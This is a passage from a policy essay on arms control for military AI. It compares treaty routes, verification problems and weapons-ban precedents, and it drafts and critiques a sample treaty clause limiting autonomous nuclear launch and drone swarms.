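A CCW protocol and a separate treaty are equally binding on the states that join them, but any CCW member can block a protocol. Russia and the United States kept binding rules out of the November 2026 mandate, as Løvold reported. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, therefore recommends copying the Oslo process, which produced the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Willing states would set a goal and a deadline, include campaigners, and vote instead of waiting for consensus.

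AMC Insights accepts that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but argues that because of the Oslo treaty, using cluster munitions now harms a country's reputation. This effect is real but limited. The United States never joined the treaty, and in 2023 it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine despite the unease of allies that had joined.

A treaty probably has its greatest effect inside the countries that join. Unlike a joint statement, it requires their lawyers to reject the banned weapon at legal review, and it may lead their parliaments to make building the weapon a crime.

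### Double distinguishability

Kahl points out that arms control is especially difficult when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike. He says AI has a "double-distinguishability problem". First, software with military uses is likely to be on both civilian and military networks. A program that finds weaknesses in computer systems could protect a bank or help an army attack one. Second, military platforms with AI look like those without it. Two drones could look identical in a satellite photograph even if only one needs a human to approve its attacks.

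Letting inspectors look inside the drones would help, but the inspectors might also learn how to defeat them. Kahl expects this fear of espionage to discourage one or both countries from making agreements.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a similar idea on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier because inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

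| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: states had several ways to check limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits but restricted or avoided inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Satellites and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies that have many uses and are hard to recognise fall into a "dead zone" for arms control. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the same position.

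This argument is convincing against a ban on all military AI, which hardly anyone proposes, but weaker against narrow limits. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that states monitor and manage how armies behave instead of what capabilities they have, but other states can then respond only after the damage is done. A late response may be acceptable when a drone fires on a patrol boat, but it is useless against a machine that can start a nuclear war.

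### What another country could check

The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable test exists for AI. Researchers can't yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and a model that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards.

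Some limits are still much easier to observe than others.

| What the limit covers | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Large exercises | Yes, with notice and observers |
| Deployment of many drones near a border | Mostly, by satellite |
| Warhead size | Yes, if inspectors can open the weapon |
| Use in an attack | Partly, from wreckage and video, but these may not show whether a human approved it |
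| Training of very large models | Perhaps within a few years |
| Human approval of each attack | Barely, since an army can keep misleading records |
| Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | No, because armies keep them secret and can copy them in minutes |
| Software settings | No, because an army can change them once the inspectors leave |

Researchers are most optimistic about verification at data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. Oxford Martin AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often replace technical tools that aren't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets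 out six layers of checks and examines how to combine them so that each covers weaknesses in the others.

This work could support an agreement on the largest models, including ones that advise generals. It helps less with weapons, because the software that recognises targets can run on a small chip inside a drone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI. The same objection applies to that proposal, which also rests on the untested assumption that more computing power means more military risk.

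*AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes ways to check whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI, and which functions the AI could command. An inspector might confirm that the computer has no connection to the weapon release. The army could add a connection later, but rewiring thousands of drones takes longer than changing a setting.

Human approval is particularly hard to verify. Experts at a 2025 meeting in London warned that it would always be difficult to tell whether a human had considered a decision or merely "rubber-stamped" it, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. Most of the limits that states have discussed depend on human approval, which outsiders can barely observe.

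Better technology won't settle how much inspection is enough to verify a ban. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

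Daley worries that AI could make such disputes worse. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also helps them extract secrets from the data they collect. The inspected country then offers less data, which leaves its rival more suspicious. Daley is writing about limits on training large models, but armies would probably be even more protective of their weapons.

The amount of verification a limit needs also depends on what a state would gain by cheating. A secret automatic launch system endangers its owner and can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The Soviet Union did keep its partly automated Perimeter system secret, but it reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. By contrast, an army that secretly let its drones attack people without human approval might win a battle, and it could make the change with a software update. An unverified promise is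 therefore much more likely to hold for nuclear launch than for drones.

### Why some weapons bans held

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. It is a CCW protocol, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. It prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and states adopted it before any army had used such weapons widely. CNAS (2022) judged that the ban had worked remarkably well.

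The protocol has lasted without inspectors or any other formal verification, although *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) argues that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. One reason is that armies gave up little. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Violations that blinded hundreds of soldiers would also be hard to hide.

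The biological weapons treaty shows what can happen when cheating is easier to conceal. The Soviet Union helped to create the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. States have never agreed on an inspection system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* attributes this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between peaceful and military work. All of these apply to AI too. Daley adds that ordinary political disputes, including those over trade secrets and export controls, got in the way.

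The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. Chemical companies negotiated limits on inspections to protect their secrets, and AI companies would presumably want similar limits. But inspectors couldn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined. The other members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which was a small penalty for gassing civilians. Still, investigators established what had happened, and few governments wanted to defend the attacks.

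The treaty banning nuclear weapons is legally binding, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will stigmatize the weapons over time. They may be right, but a similar treaty on military AI, without the United States, Russia and China, would not protect anyone from those countries' systems in the meantime.

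The landmine ban shows that even a successful treaty can lose members when they feel threatened. States agreed it in 1997, and its members have since destroyed tens of millions of mines. Russia never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they might need mines to defend their borders. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

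A treaty can be slower and more public to leave than a joint statement, though opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a country bordering Russia would keep one. The five countries that left the landmine treaty had to give six months' notice, while a government can abandon a joint statement immediately. About 160 other countries stayed in the treaty.

In these cases, how much an army wanted the weapon seems to have mattered more than the legal form of the ban. CNAS (2022) notes that attempts to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities failed, and armed forces found both very useful in wartime. By that standard, a ban on autonomous nuclear launch has good prospects, while the prospects for a ban on drones that hunt people are worse and decline each year as armies plan more around them. Software that nominates targets is already in wide use, so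 the blinding-laser precedent offers little support for banning it.

### Red lines that work like taboos

Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, wants the United States, China and other leading powers to agree on military uses of AI that are "strictly off limits". These red lines would work like taboos, making clear what nobody may do. Sun doesn't list the forbidden uses, but says that nuclear command and identifying targets for lethal attacks need strict human control, while some surveillance and logistics systems could gradually run by themselves. Sun also says that human control must be demonstrable, because in many systems the human only gives formal approval.

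A taboo can restrain countries that no treaty binds. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars think a taboo is part of the reason, although fear of retaliation is another. But people have to notice a violation before they can be outraged by it. A taboo could form against machines that launch nuclear missiles, because everyone understands what that means, but it is hard to imagine one about how many seconds an officer spends on each target.

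Xiao Qian, also writing from the Chinese side, uses "red lines" differently, to mean the areas in which a country's security makes cooperation impossible. Xiao wants each country to mark these areas and then not keep expanding them, so that the two can cooperate on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. This is useful advice for diplomats, but it does not ban any weapon. Readers of a joint US–Chinese text on "red lines" could therefore take the term to mean either banned systems or areas closed to cooperation, so the negotiators should define it first.

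### The case for voluntary restraint

Shanahan sees voluntary self-regulation as more realistic than a global ban. He hopes that governments using his risk levels would become more open with one another, and might eventually agree on shared terms, testing principles and limits on spreading the technology to those who ignore the law of war. Anand and Nagaich (2026), two Indian military officers, one retired, also think a blanket ban isn't feasible. They think the same of strict governance, and see confidence-building measures as the only pragmatic solution. Among other things, they want each country to publish its own red lines, report incidents and set up crisis hotlines.

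The main advantage of a political commitment is that it could include the countries that matter most. A modest promise by the United States and China might prevent more harm than a strict treaty among states with no advanced weapons. Governments can also update a voluntary standard as the technology changes, whereas amending a treaty takes years.

Campaigners reply that voluntary principles have not restrained use. Løvold reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the November conference that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI for targeting, and that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk. The United States wrote the 2023 Political Declaration and still used AI to help choose targets at great speed in Iran. The declaration forbids no particular use, so the United States didn't necessarily break it, which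 rather supports the campaigners' point. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* adds that even the voluntary texts are losing support.

The campaigners are right about the record, although an army might have cancelled a dangerous project because of its principles without telling anyone. But their argument shows only that promises are weak. It doesn't show that a treaty would work better, since a treaty that the United States and Russia refused to join would not have restrained them either.

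States can use both political commitments and binding bans. In 1925 they banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was relatively easy to observe, and decades later they banned possession. The experts at The Future Society's meeting preferred gradual steps through existing laws and purchasing rules to waiting for an ambitious treaty. For AI, the United States and China could similarly start with a written promise on nuclear launch while willing states negotiate a treaty on weapons that hunt people. Governments might use the promise as an excuse to stop there, so the treaty talks should have their own deadline.

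### A sample clause

A treaty based on the severity of harm might include this clause:

> No Party shall develop, deploy or use a system in which AI can start an attack that could kill 1,000 or more people, unless a human has decided to carry out that attack.

The clause has no exception for military advantage or a low probability of failure. It resembles Shanahan's top risk level, which covers both development and use. It also resembles a red line from The Future Society's meeting that would prohibit any AI able to launch nuclear weapons by itself.

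The clause is vague, and the words "could kill" are the biggest problem. A small drone could kill 1,000 people if it hit the right part of a dam, so a strict reading might ban almost every autonomous weapon. Changing "could" to "is expected to" would fix that but let each army rely on its own forecast. The clause also counts soldiers' deaths, so it would prohibit an autonomous missile that could sink an aircraft carrier. And it doesn't define a human decision, so an officer could satisfy it by pressing a button after two seconds.

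An army could evade the clause in several ways. If one drone in four kills somebody, an army needs 4,000 drones to kill 1,000 people. It could launch them as five swarms of 800 and argue that each attack would kill only 200. It could avoid the clause altogether by having software propose thousands of targets for officers to approve. Or it could build a swarm that needs human approval and remove that requirement with a software update on the first day of a war.

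Outsiders trying to verify a ban could count large numbers of drones and launchers, but they could not check the software or the quality of the human decision. They could not observe the early stages of development at all. Forbidding development is still worthwhile because it would give engineers and lawyers inside each country a reason to refuse to take part.

The clause works better if its drafters use severity to choose which weapons to list and leave the number of deaths out of the text:

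> No Party shall develop, deploy or use a system in which software can launch a nuclear weapon, or 500 or more armed drones under common control, unless a human has authorised that attack with enough time and information to refuse it.

Inspectors can count drones more easily than future deaths, and the phrase "common control" makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a swarm into smaller groups. The limit of 500 drones is arbitrary, and some army would build a swarm of 499. At one death for every four drones, that swarm would kill about 125 people, which is terrible but far below the original threshold for deaths. The drafters would have to lower the limit if drones became deadlier.

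The phrase "enough time and information" is still vague. The treaty could require armies to record how long each decision took and what the officer saw, and to hand over those records after a suspicious attack. An army could forge the records, but it would have to involve more people in the lie.

The revised clause still wouldn't cover software that nominates targets one at a time. National rules on checking and record-keeping are probably a better way to limit such software, at least until outsiders can verify more. The clause also doesn't set a penalty. Daley recommends that the parties to an agreement on AI decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. For this clause, they could agree that an unexplained launch triggers an inspection within days, and that a country that refuses the inspection loses access to the other parties' military technology.
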